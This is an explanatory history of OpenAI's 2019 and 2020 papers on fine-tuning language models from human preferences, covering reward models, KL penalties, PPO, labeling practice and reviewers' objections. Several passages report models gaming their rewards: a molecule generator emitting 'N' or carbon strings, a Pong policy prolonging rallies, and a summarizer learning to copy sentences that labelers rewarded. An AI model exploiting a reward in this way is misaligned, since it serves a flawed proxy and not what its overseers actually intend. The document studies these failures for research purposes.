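# OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 preference fine-tuning of language models, and what later assistants took from it

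## The method in outline, and the work it drew on

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Two OpenAI papers applied it to large pretrained language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained models to continue book passages in a positive or vividly descriptive style, and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) worked only on summaries, using larger models and a different way of collecting judgements. Over the next two years, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind used a very similar procedure to train question-answering systems and assistants.

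### Predicting text and writing well

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. To write, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Pretraining is the long first phase, in which the model is trained to make these predictions on a huge body of existing text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, the model that Ziegler and colleagues later used. OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, but it could also do some reading comprehension, translation and summarization. To get a summary, OpenAI's researchers gave it an article followed by "TL;DR:", short for "too long; didn't read", and had it continue the text.

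A likely continuation is not necessarily a good one. The usual remedy was supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further to imitate demonstrations, or example answers written by people. Stiennon and colleagues gave three reasons why this falls short. The training treats important departures from a demonstration, such as made-up facts, the same as trivial ones, such as synonyms. It pushes the model to give some probability to every demonstration, including bad ones. And during training the model always continues text that a person wrote, but in use it continues its own, so an early mistake can lead it into kinds of text it has never had to continue. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the same gap for assistants, since predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's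 instructions helpfully and safely.

Reinforcement learning is an alternative that needs no example to copy, only a reward, which is a number measuring how well the system did. In a video game, the points can serve as the reward. Nobody knows how to write a program that computes the quality of a summary. People can judge it, but they are slow. Ziegler and colleagues put two million outputs through each training run, and even for summarization they paid for only about 60,000 human judgements. Their method has to make those judgements cover all two million outputs.

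### The loop

Suppose the task is to summarize a Reddit post. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a reinforcement learning term for any rule that picks the next action, which here is the next token. Because the policy draws its tokens at random, it can produce several different summaries of one post. A paid labeler reads them and picks the best, and each choice is called a comparison. The labeler picks from four summaries in the 2019 paper and from two in the 2020 paper.

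The researchers then train a separate network, the reward model, on the comparisons. (Anthropic calls its version a preference model.) It starts from a language model, which already contains much information about text, and adds a new final layer that outputs a single score. Training adjusts the network until it tends to score the summaries that labelers chose higher than the ones they rejected. It can then score summaries that no person has read.

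In the next stage, the policy writes summaries and the reward model scores each finished one. The learning algorithm then makes the tokens of better-than-expected summaries more probable and those of worse-than-expected summaries less so. Another network, the value function, provides the expectation by predicting the reward still to come, which makes the updates less noisy. Both OpenAI papers used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far a single update can change the policy.

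The reward model is the weak point because it estimates human preferences from a limited number of choices. A policy optimized too hard against it can produce texts that score well but read badly, a problem called overoptimization. To limit this, both papers subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy drifts from a frozen reference model. In the 2019 paper, the reference was the pretrained model (with some extra training on books for the style tasks), and in the 2020 paper it was a model trained to imitate Reddit summaries.

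The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model. Each text the policy writes has a probability under the policy and a probability under the reference model. The KL divergence is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, averaged over many such texts and expressed in nats. The two models behave identically at zero nats, and at one nat a typical output is about 2.7 times as probable under the policy as under the reference.

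Ziegler and colleagues used this KL penalty to keep the outputs varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. The penalty also helped define the style tasks, because labelers judged only the style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic.

The KL penalty is separate from the limit inside PPO. PPO keeps each update small by comparing the policy with its state just before that update. With that limit alone, many small updates could still take the policy far from ordinary language, so the KL penalty compares the policy with a fixed starting point throughout training.

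As the policy changes, so do its outputs, and comparisons between old outputs become a poorer guide to the new ones. The researchers therefore repeat the loop, sampling from the new policy, sending the results to labelers and refitting the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues did this online for summarization, with labelers working while the policy trained, whereas Stiennon and colleagues collected large batches between training runs. A reward model can also be used more simply, without reinforcement learning. In best-of-n, or rejection sampling, the system draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, which takes more computing for every answer but leaves the policy unchanged.

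### Where the parts came from

The 2019 paper built this loop largely from existing parts. Its method for learning a reward came from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei co-wrote both papers.

Christiano and colleagues worked with simulated robots and Atari video games. A person watched two one-to-two-second clips of the system's behaviour and marked one as better, the two as equal, or the pair as impossible to compare. The researchers fitted a reward network to these choices while training the policy on the network's current rewards. The difference between two clips' rewards gives the chance that a person prefers one of them, just as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

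With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as those trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the system improved substantially on most of the seven games, but it never learned to beat the first level of Qbert. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, from 900 comparisons collected in less than an hour. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. The team estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing, so human feedback was no longer prohibitively expensive.

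Two observations from Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper reappear in the language work. The first is that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. Ziegler and colleagues found the same in their early trials. The second is that when every comparison came from the start of training, the policy could exploit what the reward had missed. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to keep giving feedback as the policy trains. They did not claim the basic idea as their own, as Riad Akrour and colleagues had taken the same approach in 2012 and 2014. The 2017 paper applied it to much larger problems.

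*Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the 2019 paper, explained that the company moved on from simulated games and robots because they do not capture the complexity of language. Language also brings a new difficulty, because a pretrained model, unlike an untrained robot, can already write, and careless training on a reward can wreck that ability.

Jaques, Gu and colleagues had met this difficulty in music, in *Sequence Tutor* (2016, presented at a conference in 2017). They trained a network on melodies from 30,000 songs and froze a copy of it. They then trained another copy to follow rules of composition, with a penalty on its KL divergence from the frozen one. They reasoned that hand-written rules describe a good tune only in part, so the network should keep what it had learned from real songs. In the original network's melodies, 63% of notes belonged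 to an excessively repeated run. After training almost none did, and listeners preferred the results. A version trained on the rules alone drifted until its choices were about as likely under the original network as random ones. The same paper has an early case of a model gaming its reward. In an experiment on drug-like molecules, the network scored well by repeatedly producing the one-letter molecule "N" or long strings of carbon, and the researchers had to add penalties to stop it.

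Two years later Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, applied KL control to chatbots. They inferred people's approval from signs in the conversation, such as positive sentiment, longer replies and the number of times a user typed "ha", and trained on a fixed set of 14,232 exchanges. They also rewarded the bots for asking questions. A bot trained without the KL penalty asked a question every turn and filled every reply to its maximum length with phrases like "where did you say to me?" Bots trained with the penalty wrote plausible sentences and became more cheerful and polite. Human raters gave them about 14 to 15 points out of a possible 35, compared with 11 to 12 for the bots without it.

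Those scores support the penalty more strongly than the reward. Users reacted more warmly to the trained versions than to the chatbot before any reinforcement learning, but did not rate their quality higher. Jaques and colleagues also argued that asking people for explicit judgements does not scale, since their own users rarely voted. OpenAI adopted the penalty but paid labelers to make explicit choices.

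PPO also came from OpenAI. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to update the policy several times on each batch of experience. With earlier methods, this often changed the policy so much that it collapsed. PPO tracks the ratio of each action's current probability to its probability when the batch began. Once that ratio differs from one by more than a set amount (20% in the version that did best), the algorithm stops rewarding further movement in that direction. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, this version averaged 0.82. With no limit, the average was −0.39, worse than acting at random. Christiano and colleagues had used two older algorithms, so the pairing of PPO with a reward learned from comparisons does not come from their paper.

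The method also drew on generative pretraining. Ziegler and colleagues built both the policy and the reward model on a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Pretraining may have left little for the labelers to teach, which would explain why 5,000 comparisons were enough for the style tasks. Earlier work had found that pretrained models can learn to tell positive text from negative with very few labelled examples.

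### A parallel attempt at summarization

In the same month as the 2019 paper, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) at the Technical University of Darmstadt and Bar-Ilan University published a similar idea in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*. Other researchers were using ROUGE, the standard automatic score for summaries, as a reward. ROUGE counts the word sequences that a summary shares with a human-written one. Böhm and colleagues compared it with crowdworkers' ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles and found a correlation of only about 0.3. The raters judged fewer than half of the summaries with high ROUGE scores to be good. A reward model trained on the ratings reached a correlation of about 0.5 and didn't need a human-written summary for comparison. It worked somewhat better when they trained it on which of two summaries had the higher rating than when they trained it to reproduce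 the ratings.

They then used this reward to train two summarizers. Five readers rated the output of the first, which copies whole sentences, at 2.52 on a three-point scale, compared with 2.27 and 1.66 for two leading systems. The second also rephrases what it selects. Its average rating was 2.20 when trained with the learned reward and 1.75 when trained with ROUGE. The trials used only 30 and 20 articles, respectively, but the differences were statistically significant.

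Böhm and colleagues at Darmstadt also learned a reward for summaries from human ratings and optimized it with reinforcement learning, and Ziegler and colleagues cite their paper as concurrent work. Böhm and colleagues used reinforcement learning to choose which sentences to take from the article, while OpenAI used it to train a large language model to choose every token. Böhm and colleagues also relied on ratings that another group had already collected, and never sent their new summaries back to people to improve the reward. They describe no KL penalty.

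### The six systems

Four later systems from three laboratories applied the training loop to tasks other than stories and summaries. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, gave GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, a text-only web browser so that it could quote sources in its answers. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on the wide mix of requests OpenAI's customers typed. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and for harm. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, built Sparrow at DeepMind. Sparrow can search the web, and its labelers judged whether it had broken specific rules as well as which reply they liked best.

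| System | Laboratory | Date | Task | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2019 paper | OpenAI | September 2019 | Continuing text in a given style; summaries | GPT-2, 774 million parameters |
| The 2020 paper | OpenAI | September 2020 | Summaries of Reddit posts | GPT-3-style models, 1.3 and 6.7 billion |
| WebGPT | OpenAI | December 2021 | Long answers with references | GPT-3, up to 175 billion |
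| InstructGPT | OpenAI | March 2022 | Following written instructions | GPT-3, up to 175 billion |
| Anthropic's assistant | Anthropic | April 2022 | Helpful and harmless conversation | Anthropic's own models, up to 52 billion |
| Sparrow | DeepMind | September 2022 | Answering questions in conversation | Chinchilla, 70 billion |

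## What the 2019 and 2020 experiments found

In 2019, the method worked on style tasks with only 5,000 comparisons, but a model trained the same way on 60,000 comparisons of summaries learned to copy sentences from the text it was supposed to summarize. The 2020 paper was largely an attempt to improve on those summaries.

### Continuing a story in a given style

For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues took excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens from BookCorpus, a large collection of books, and had GPT-2 continue each one by 24 tokens, about a sentence or two. Labelers chose the most positive and happy continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. For the second task, the researchers told them to count only physical details, such as how a scene looks, sounds or smells.

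The researchers first tried the loop with a program in place of the labeler. They trained a small classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, and used it to select the continuation with the highest score. For comparison, they also trained the policy directly on the classifier's scores. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices, learning from comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the scores directly.

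Real labelers needed to make far fewer choices. In the final test, each model continued 1,024 excerpts, and three labelers voted on each. The model trained on 5,000 human comparisons beat the untuned GPT-2 by 88% to 12% on sentiment and by 86% to 14% on descriptiveness. It also beat a model tuned to the Amazon classifier by 77% to 23%. The printed samples suggest why the classifier was a poor substitute for people. The model trained on it wrote "I love this whole room", which sounds like a hotel review, in the middle of a tense scene from a novel.

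More labels helped little, with a model trained on 20,000 comparisons beating one trained on 5,000 by 52% to 48% on sentiment and 53% to 47% on descriptiveness. Online collection didn't help much either, with an even split on sentiment and a 52% to 48% lead on descriptiveness. With 2,500 comparisons, the results were still good on sentiment but poor on descriptiveness, which Ziegler and colleagues attributed to randomness in training.

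These were narrow targets, however. Labelers had asked for happiness, and a smile is an easy way to add it. The paper prints nine continuations from the sentiment model trained on human choices, and seven of them contain a smile. In one excerpt, three people walk up to the counter of a police station, and the officer smiles at them in all three of its continuations.

### The summarizer that copied

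For summarization, Ziegler and colleagues used two existing datasets. CNN/Daily Mail pairs news articles with the highlights the news sites published alongside them. TL;DR pairs Reddit posts with the short summaries the posters added at the end. These human-written highlights and summaries are called reference summaries. GPT-2 took up to 500 tokens of an article or post as input and generated a summary of up to 75 tokens.

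The main model learned only from the comparisons collected online, not from the reference summaries. The researchers compared it with several alternatives, again on 1,024 texts with three votes each. One was a supervised model that imitated the reference summaries. Another, lead-3, copies the first three sentences of the text.

| The 60,000-label model compared with | Wins on Reddit posts | Wins on news articles |
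|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised model | 97% | 80% |
| Supervised model, then the same feedback training | 80% | 74% |
| Same number of labels, all collected offline | 64% | 65% |
| Human-written reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| Lead-3 | 45% | 40% |

People preferred the 2019 language model's summaries to human reference summaries 96% of the time, but this result is less remarkable because lead-3 did slightly better. People preferred lead-3 to the reference summaries by 97% to 3% on Reddit and by 89% to 11% on news.

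The model behaved much like lead-3, a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the source. In its summaries, 71% of sentences for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles were copied word for word from the source, compared with about 1% and 3% in the reference summaries. Nothing in the model's design favoured copying, so the copying must have come from the training.

The model did vary which sentences it copied. About 28% of its Reddit summaries began with the first three words of the post, but only 0.2% did when the post opened with a word like "hi" or "okay". For news articles, the share fell from 78% to 1.4% when the article opened with a label and a colon, such as "Winner:". The untuned GPT-2 skipped such openings too, so Ziegler and colleagues could not show that the reward model had learned anything beyond a preference for copying.

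Copying kept the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 of each model's summaries from each dataset and found that the copying model made only supported statements in 26 of its Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries. The supervised model did so in 8 and 19, and untuned GPT-2 in 6 of each. Models that paraphrased often swapped people's names or joined parts of different sentences into a false statement.

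Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations for the copying. One is that copying was the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told labelers that a summary was bad if it contained information that wasn't in the text, and did not mention copying. Untuned GPT-2 sometimes copied by chance. Those summaries were accurate, so labelers chose them, and training made copying more common.

This can't be the only reason, because labelers also preferred copied text to the reference summaries, which the researchers thought were accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Labelers may also have been taking a shortcut, since checking that a sentence appears in the post is much quicker than judging whether it is a good summary. In its announcement, OpenAI described the rule labelers seemed to follow as "if the summary copies, then select it." If they did follow that rule, the training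 worked as intended, because the model learned what labelers rewarded.

When the researchers applied the same feedback training to the supervised model, the resulting model copied much less. Only 6% of its sentences on Reddit and 30% on news were copies. It also had the best ROUGE scores of the models they trained, but labelers still preferred the copying model by 80% to 20% on Reddit and 74% to 26% on news.

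The evidence for online collection is weaker than the paper's introduction suggests. Ziegler and colleagues write there that labelers preferred the online model on Reddit posts 71% of the time, but the figure in their results table is 64%. The results were also noisy. On Reddit, labelers preferred the model trained on 60,000 labels to one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, though the extra labels are unlikely to have made it worse. Repeating the training with human labelers was expensive, and the researchers acknowledged that the online model's advantage in ROUGE on news might be largely noise.

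### The 2020 experiment

Stiennon and colleagues kept the 2019 training loop but changed almost everything else. They trained only on Reddit posts, because copying text from a news article already produces a summary that is hard to improve on. They also cleaned up the data, since some of the original reference summaries were jokes. One of the random examples printed in the 2019 paper reads, in full, "Emma music gud yes very love magic". From about three million posts, the researchers kept 123,169, choosing forums that a general reader could follow and summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. About two thirds of the posts they kept are about relationships.

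The new models had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters and started from supervised versions trained to imitate the filtered reference summaries. The team collected about 65,000 comparisons in batches and trained the labelers until they agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

In the main test, labelers compared each model's summary with the one the poster had written. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model's summary 61% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model's about 70% of the time. They preferred the summary from a supervised model ten times the size of the smaller feedback model only 43% of the time. This is roughly what one would expect from imitation, since a model that copies the style of Reddit users should write about as well as they do.

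Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coverage of the important points, coherence and overall quality. The feedback models scored higher than the supervised models on all four, with the largest difference in coverage. The larger feedback model got a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the reference summaries.

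In its announcement of the 2020 paper, OpenAI cautioned that a model that beats the reference summaries has probably not reached human level, because people can write better summaries than those. It also noted that the models trained on human feedback still wrote some inaccurate summaries.

The new models did not fall back on copying. Stiennon and colleagues measured how many of a summary's pairs of neighbouring words also appeared, in the same order, in the post. For the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model it was 46%, slightly less than the 49% for the supervised model and well below the 61% for the untuned one. The smaller feedback model copied slightly more than its supervised counterpart, at 53% compared with 49%. (The 2019 paper counted whole sentences, so its figures are not comparable.)

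It is unclear which change caused the improvement, because Stiennon and colleagues changed the starting point, the labelers, the data and the size of the models all at once, and they did not test the 2019 model alongside the new ones. OpenAI stressed the better labelers, which are a plausible cause, but the 2019 results had already shown that starting from a supervised model removes most of the copying, even with the old labelers.

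### How much of the gain was length

The feedback models also wrote longer summaries, which labelers tended to prefer. According to OpenAI, the summaries ended up at the maximum length the task allowed. A longer summary can cover more of the post, so some of the improvement might have come from the added length.

To estimate how much, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the labelers' choices. It predicts which of two summaries a labeler will prefer from the systems that wrote them and the ratio of their lengths. In symbols, the chance that a labeler prefers a summary by system A to one by system B is

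σ(a − b + c · log(length of A's summary / length of B's summary)),

where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, a and b stand for the quality of the two systems, and c is the effect of length. If the two summaries are equally long, the logarithm is zero and only the difference in quality remains.

Correcting for length lowered the larger feedback model's win rate against the reference summaries from 70% to about 65%. Length also explained about a third of the model's lead over the supervised model of the same size. When the researchers grouped summaries by length, the feedback model did better than the supervised one at every length.

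The correction is fairly crude because it assumes that extra length helps every system equally. It is also debatable whether to correct for length at all. If a task allows 48 tokens and readers want more of the story, it is reasonable to use all 48. But a win rate alone can't show whether a model has learned to choose more wisely what to include or only to write more.

### Summarizing the news without training on it

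Stiennon and colleagues next gave their Reddit-trained models news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset. The models had seen news during pretraining, but none of the summaries or comparisons used to train them came from news. Because the summaries differed so much in length, labelers rated each one from 1 to 7.

| Source of the summary | Average length in characters | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
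| Supervised on Reddit, 6.7 billion | 127 | 4.41 |
| Pretrained only, 6.7 billion | 142 | 4.60 |
| Human feedback on Reddit, 6.7 billion | 175 | 5.25 |
| Supervised on news, 6.7 billion | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-written reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, Google's 11-billion-parameter model, supervised on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| Lead-3 | 475 | 6.23 |

A model trained to imitate Reddit summaries scored slightly lower on news articles than a model with no summary training. The model trained on human feedback did better. Its summaries were a little over half as long as those from a model of the same size trained on news, and they scored almost as well. This suggests that the human comparisons had taught it something about summaries in general, beyond the habits of Reddit users.

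OpenAI went further in its announcement and said that, after controlling for length, the feedback model's summaries rated higher than the human-written ones. This claim relies on a lot of extrapolation. Among the feedback model's news summaries, each extra 100 characters was associated with a rating 0.87 points higher. Extending that trend to the references' average of 314 characters gives a rating of about 6.5, which would put the model above even lead-3. But most of the model's summaries were within 30 characters of its average of 175, and nobody knows whether the trend would continue to 314.

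Labelers again rated lead-3 highest, and this time the researchers trusted the labelers. Stiennon and colleagues checked 143 of these judgements for problems. In 20 of them, the labeler had rated lead-3 at least three points above the reference summary. Thirteen of those 20 reference summaries left out a key point of the article, and ten contained information that was not in it. This is probably because the reference summaries are highlights that news sites write for readers who have already seen the headline, and the dataset leaves the headline out. The researchers concluded that the labelers' judgements were reasonable and that the highlights make questionable reference summaries.

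The 2019 labelers may therefore have had good reason to prefer the first three sentences of a news article (lead-3) to its reference summary. The shortcut explanation is more plausible for Reddit posts, where the 2019 labelers preferred lead-3 to the posters' own summaries by 97% to 3%, while simple copying did poorly with the 2020 labelers. The two Reddit results are not strictly comparable, however, because the filtering done between them had removed many of the worst reference summaries.

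### ROUGE stops working as the models improve

In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues also tested how well ROUGE, the word-overlap score, predicts what people prefer. When two summaries came from a supervised model, labelers preferred the one with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. For summaries from the larger model trained on human feedback, the rate was 50%, no better than chance.

ROUGE's agreement with labelers dropped partly because pairs of summaries by the better model, the one trained on human feedback, were harder to tell apart. Labelers agreed with each other about 60% of the time on these pairs, compared with 71% for the supervised model of the same size. The reward model's agreement with labelers fell by about as much as ROUGE's, from 70% to 62%, but ROUGE was already so close to chance that a similar fall left it no better than chance. A researcher who relied on ROUGE could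 therefore see a supervised model improve, but could not tell which of the feedback model's summaries were better.

The team also tested ROUGE as a target using best-of-n sampling, which generated up to 2,048 summaries of a post and kept the one that scored highest under either ROUGE or a reward model. As the number of summaries grew, the quality of those selected by ROUGE peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than the quality of those selected by the reward models. On Reddit posts, the models trained on human feedback had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the supervised models, although labelers preferred the feedback models.

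### What the reviewers objected to

*Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference that publishes its peer reviews. Two of the four reviewers complained that the method was hardly new. One wrote that the paper "essentially presents nothing 'novel'" and that the team had made small changes to the 2019 approach and scaled it up, but still supported the paper because the results were so strong. The meta-reviewer also saw little technical novelty, but strong results and a dataset that other researchers would probably find very useful.

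Another reviewer said the paper's claim about ROUGE was untested, and argued that if training on ROUGE worked just as well, there would be no point in collecting human feedback. The published paper includes the experiments described above, which address this objection. The same reviewer asked whether anyone had tested the claim that batches of comparisons work better than online collection. The paper reports no such test, so the move to batches rests on the practical trouble the 2019 team had with online collection.

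Reviewers also complained about missing comparisons. One wanted more summarization systems from other groups, especially Google's PEGASUS. Another wanted the 2019 model included and gave the paper a 2, partly because so many details were in the appendix. After reading the team's reply, this reviewer admitted underestimating the work and raised the score to 6.

The resources required were a further concern. Training the 6.7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days, the equivalent of one graphics processor running for most of a year, and that was only the final run. Labelers also spent thousands of hours making the comparisons. One reviewer noted that this put the system out of reach for many researchers, but accepted it as "a fact of life in pre-training research in 2020". OpenAI replied to this kind of worry by pointing to its smaller model. If a 1.3-billion-parameter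 model trained with feedback can beat a supervised model ten times its size, using feedback takes fewer resources than building larger models.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment outside OpenAI, using OpenAI's published comparisons and Pythia, a family of openly available language models. The team trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to judge the results. As in the original, larger models did better, and GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The two larger models also beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. Two runs with the smallest model failed, ending with summaries that won less than 20% of the time.

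### Were comparisons the best use of the labelers' time?

In *on learning to summarize*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) objected that the labelers who rated the 2020 paper's final models seemed to be the same people whose choices had trained them. On this reading, the main result is that a model trained on Reddit summaries is about as good as those summaries, while a model trained on the labelers' preferences naturally pleases the labelers more. Nostalgebraist thought that failing to get this result would have been a sign of serious trouble, and so wondered how much it showed.

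The objection is fair, but some evidence suggests that others shared the labelers' taste. In the comparisons behind the main result, labelers agreed with the researchers 73% of the time, as often as they agreed with one another. The replication by Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the judge, which had supplied none of the training labels and also preferred the feedback models' summaries.

Nostalgebraist also pointed out that the paper combines two ideas, learning a reward from human choices and using reinforcement learning to maximize it, and that the results don't show how much each contributed. Many errors involve only a few words. If a model writes "Paris, the capital of Canada", a labeler could mark "Canada" as wrong, and the model could learn from that directly. In the 2020 method, the labeler rejects the whole summary, and the wrong word has to be inferred during training.

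The most important gap, which the researchers acknowledged, is that they didn't compare feedback training with supervised training on equally expensive data. Their supervised models imitated summaries that Reddit users had written for free, while the feedback models benefited from thousands of hours of careful, paid work. For a fair test, they would have had to pay the same labelers to spend the same time writing excellent summaries, then train a supervised model on those. Stiennon and colleagues called this "prohibitively expensive" and left it to future work. Without that test, the 61% and 43% show that feedback training beats imitation of ordinary Reddit summaries, but not that comparisons beat good demonstrations that cost as much.

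In *Balancing the Budget* (2025), Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter studied how to divide a fixed number of training examples between demonstrations and comparisons. One of their four tasks was summarizing Reddit posts, using the TL;DR summaries as demonstrations and the comparisons from the 2020 paper. Across the tasks, demonstrations alone worked best when there were fewer than 1,000 examples in total. With more examples, a mixture of mostly comparisons generally worked best. On the Reddit task, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did as well as 20,000 with 75% demonstrations.

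This result favours comparisons, but the experiment is not quite the missing test. Raghavendra and colleagues trained on the comparisons with Direct Preference Optimization, a newer method that uses neither a separate reward model nor PPO. They assumed that a demonstration and a comparison cost the same, and their demonstrations were again summaries written by Reddit users.

In OpenAI's follow-up, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 to summarize whole novels by summarizing short passages and then summarizing the summaries. On the passages, they compared imitation of demonstrations, which were summaries written by labelers, with reinforcement learning from the labelers' comparisons of summaries. Labelers produced comparisons about three times as fast as demonstrations, and reinforcement learning improved more as the amount of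 data grew. But the reinforcement learning typically started from the best model trained on demonstrations, so its results include the benefit of both kinds of data.

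## Collecting the comparisons

All six systems learned from people's choices between outputs, but the work each choice took varied greatly. One labeler might pick the happiest of four sentences, while another might spend ten minutes checking two answers against their sources. The laboratories also differed in how closely they supervised labelers and how quickly they fed the choices back into training.

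### Choosing instead of scoring

Ziegler and colleagues first asked labelers to rate each output from 1 to 10. A rating can carry more information than a choice, but the ratings made it hard to tell good labelers from bad ones. Two careful people could rank the same texts identically but score them differently, so the researchers had to rescale each person's scores. When most scores were 7s and 8s, someone could pass the quality checks by entering those numbers without reading the texts. Scores also drifted over a training run because labelers adjusted their standards as the policy's outputs changed. In experiments on artificial tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as exact scores, so the team switched to asking labelers to pick the best of four outputs.

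Having a labeler pick the best of four options makes better use of their time than having them pick between two. A labeler judging summaries has to read the whole Reddit post first, and reading two more summaries then takes little extra effort. The choice shows that the labeler preferred one summary to the other three, but not how they would rank those three.

### Labels arriving during training

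The 2019 team got its labels from Scale AI, a data-labeling company. OpenAI's program sent Scale a post with four summaries, and Scale returned the number of the summary its workers chose. The workers learned the task from short instructions and about 100 examples that the researchers had labeled.

The online runs collected labels fastest at the start, when the policy was changing most. After an initial set, three quarters of the remaining labels were due by the halfway point of training, which paused whenever labeling fell behind this schedule. The program kept at least 1,000 requests waiting for labelers and retrained the reward model from scratch 19 times during a run.

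Scale had to check its workers at the same speed. It gave a small group of trusted labelers a large set of questions, kept the ones on which several agreed, and mixed these test questions in with the real ones. The test questions used outputs from the untuned model, so they looked just like the real questions at first but could be told apart as training changed the policy's writing.

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons why this arrangement was hard to run. The software had to collect labels, train the reward model and train the policy all at once, so a bug in any part broke the whole run. It was also difficult to improve one part at a time, and the researchers often switched back to offline training to find a fault. Finally, quality control was too slow, because by the time Scale identified a poor worker, the team might already have trained the reward model on that person's labels.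 The team thought this was partly why it had failed to notice labelers rewarding copied summaries.

In one training run, a coding error reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the policy still wrote natural English but was trained to produce the text labelers liked least. The instructions told labelers to mark down sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished. They suggested giving labelers a way to stop training, like the cord Toyota's workers can pull to stop the production line.

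"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" proposed a compromise between online and offline collection, in which comparisons are collected in batches between training runs, using samples from the latest policy. The main attraction of this plan is that it leaves time to check labels, but the 2019 experiments didn't test this. Even the offline runs used labels collected under the fast-turnaround system, because the team had expected online collection to be essential.

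### Closer supervision in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues switched to collecting comparisons in batches and took over much of the quality control. They hired labelers through the freelancing site Upwork and the labeling companies Scale and Lionbridge, and paid them by the hour rather than by the comparison. New labelers went through paid training, in which they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. After that, labelers could ask questions in a shared chat room, attend office hours or discuss disagreements with a researcher by video.

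The task became slower. Before seeing the post, a labeler read each summary and wrote down what it seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. The labeler then compared two summaries on a nine-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was. The researchers trained the reward model only on which summary the labeler preferred, but they used the confidence ratings to select clearer cases for testing it.

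These judgements could still be hard. In one example, a woman whose mother had left her was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. One summary described her general worries but wrongly said she was unsure whether to try on dresses. The other accurately reported her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law, but left out most of the story. Four labelers chose the first summary and three chose the second.

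The batches were less orderly than those proposed in 2019, because the team had no fixed plan for which models to sample from and chose whatever seemed useful at the time. About 44% of the final comparisons included a summary written by a Reddit user, and fewer than a quarter included one from a policy trained with reinforcement learning. The good results of 2020 therefore didn't depend on keeping most of the comparisons close to the latest policy.

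Slower collection meant that labelers' standards could shift over months of work. To check for this, OpenAI included some comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. The supervised model's win rate in these comparisons stayed about the same throughout the project.

### Checking sources and ranking answers

Labelers can check a summary against the original post, but they have no such text for checking an answer to a question like why some words count as rude. Nakano and colleagues dealt with this by having WebGPT quote passages from the web pages it used. Labelers judged whether a reliable quotation or common knowledge supported each claim, so they didn't have to research the claims themselves. An answer could therefore pass this test and still repeat an error in its source.

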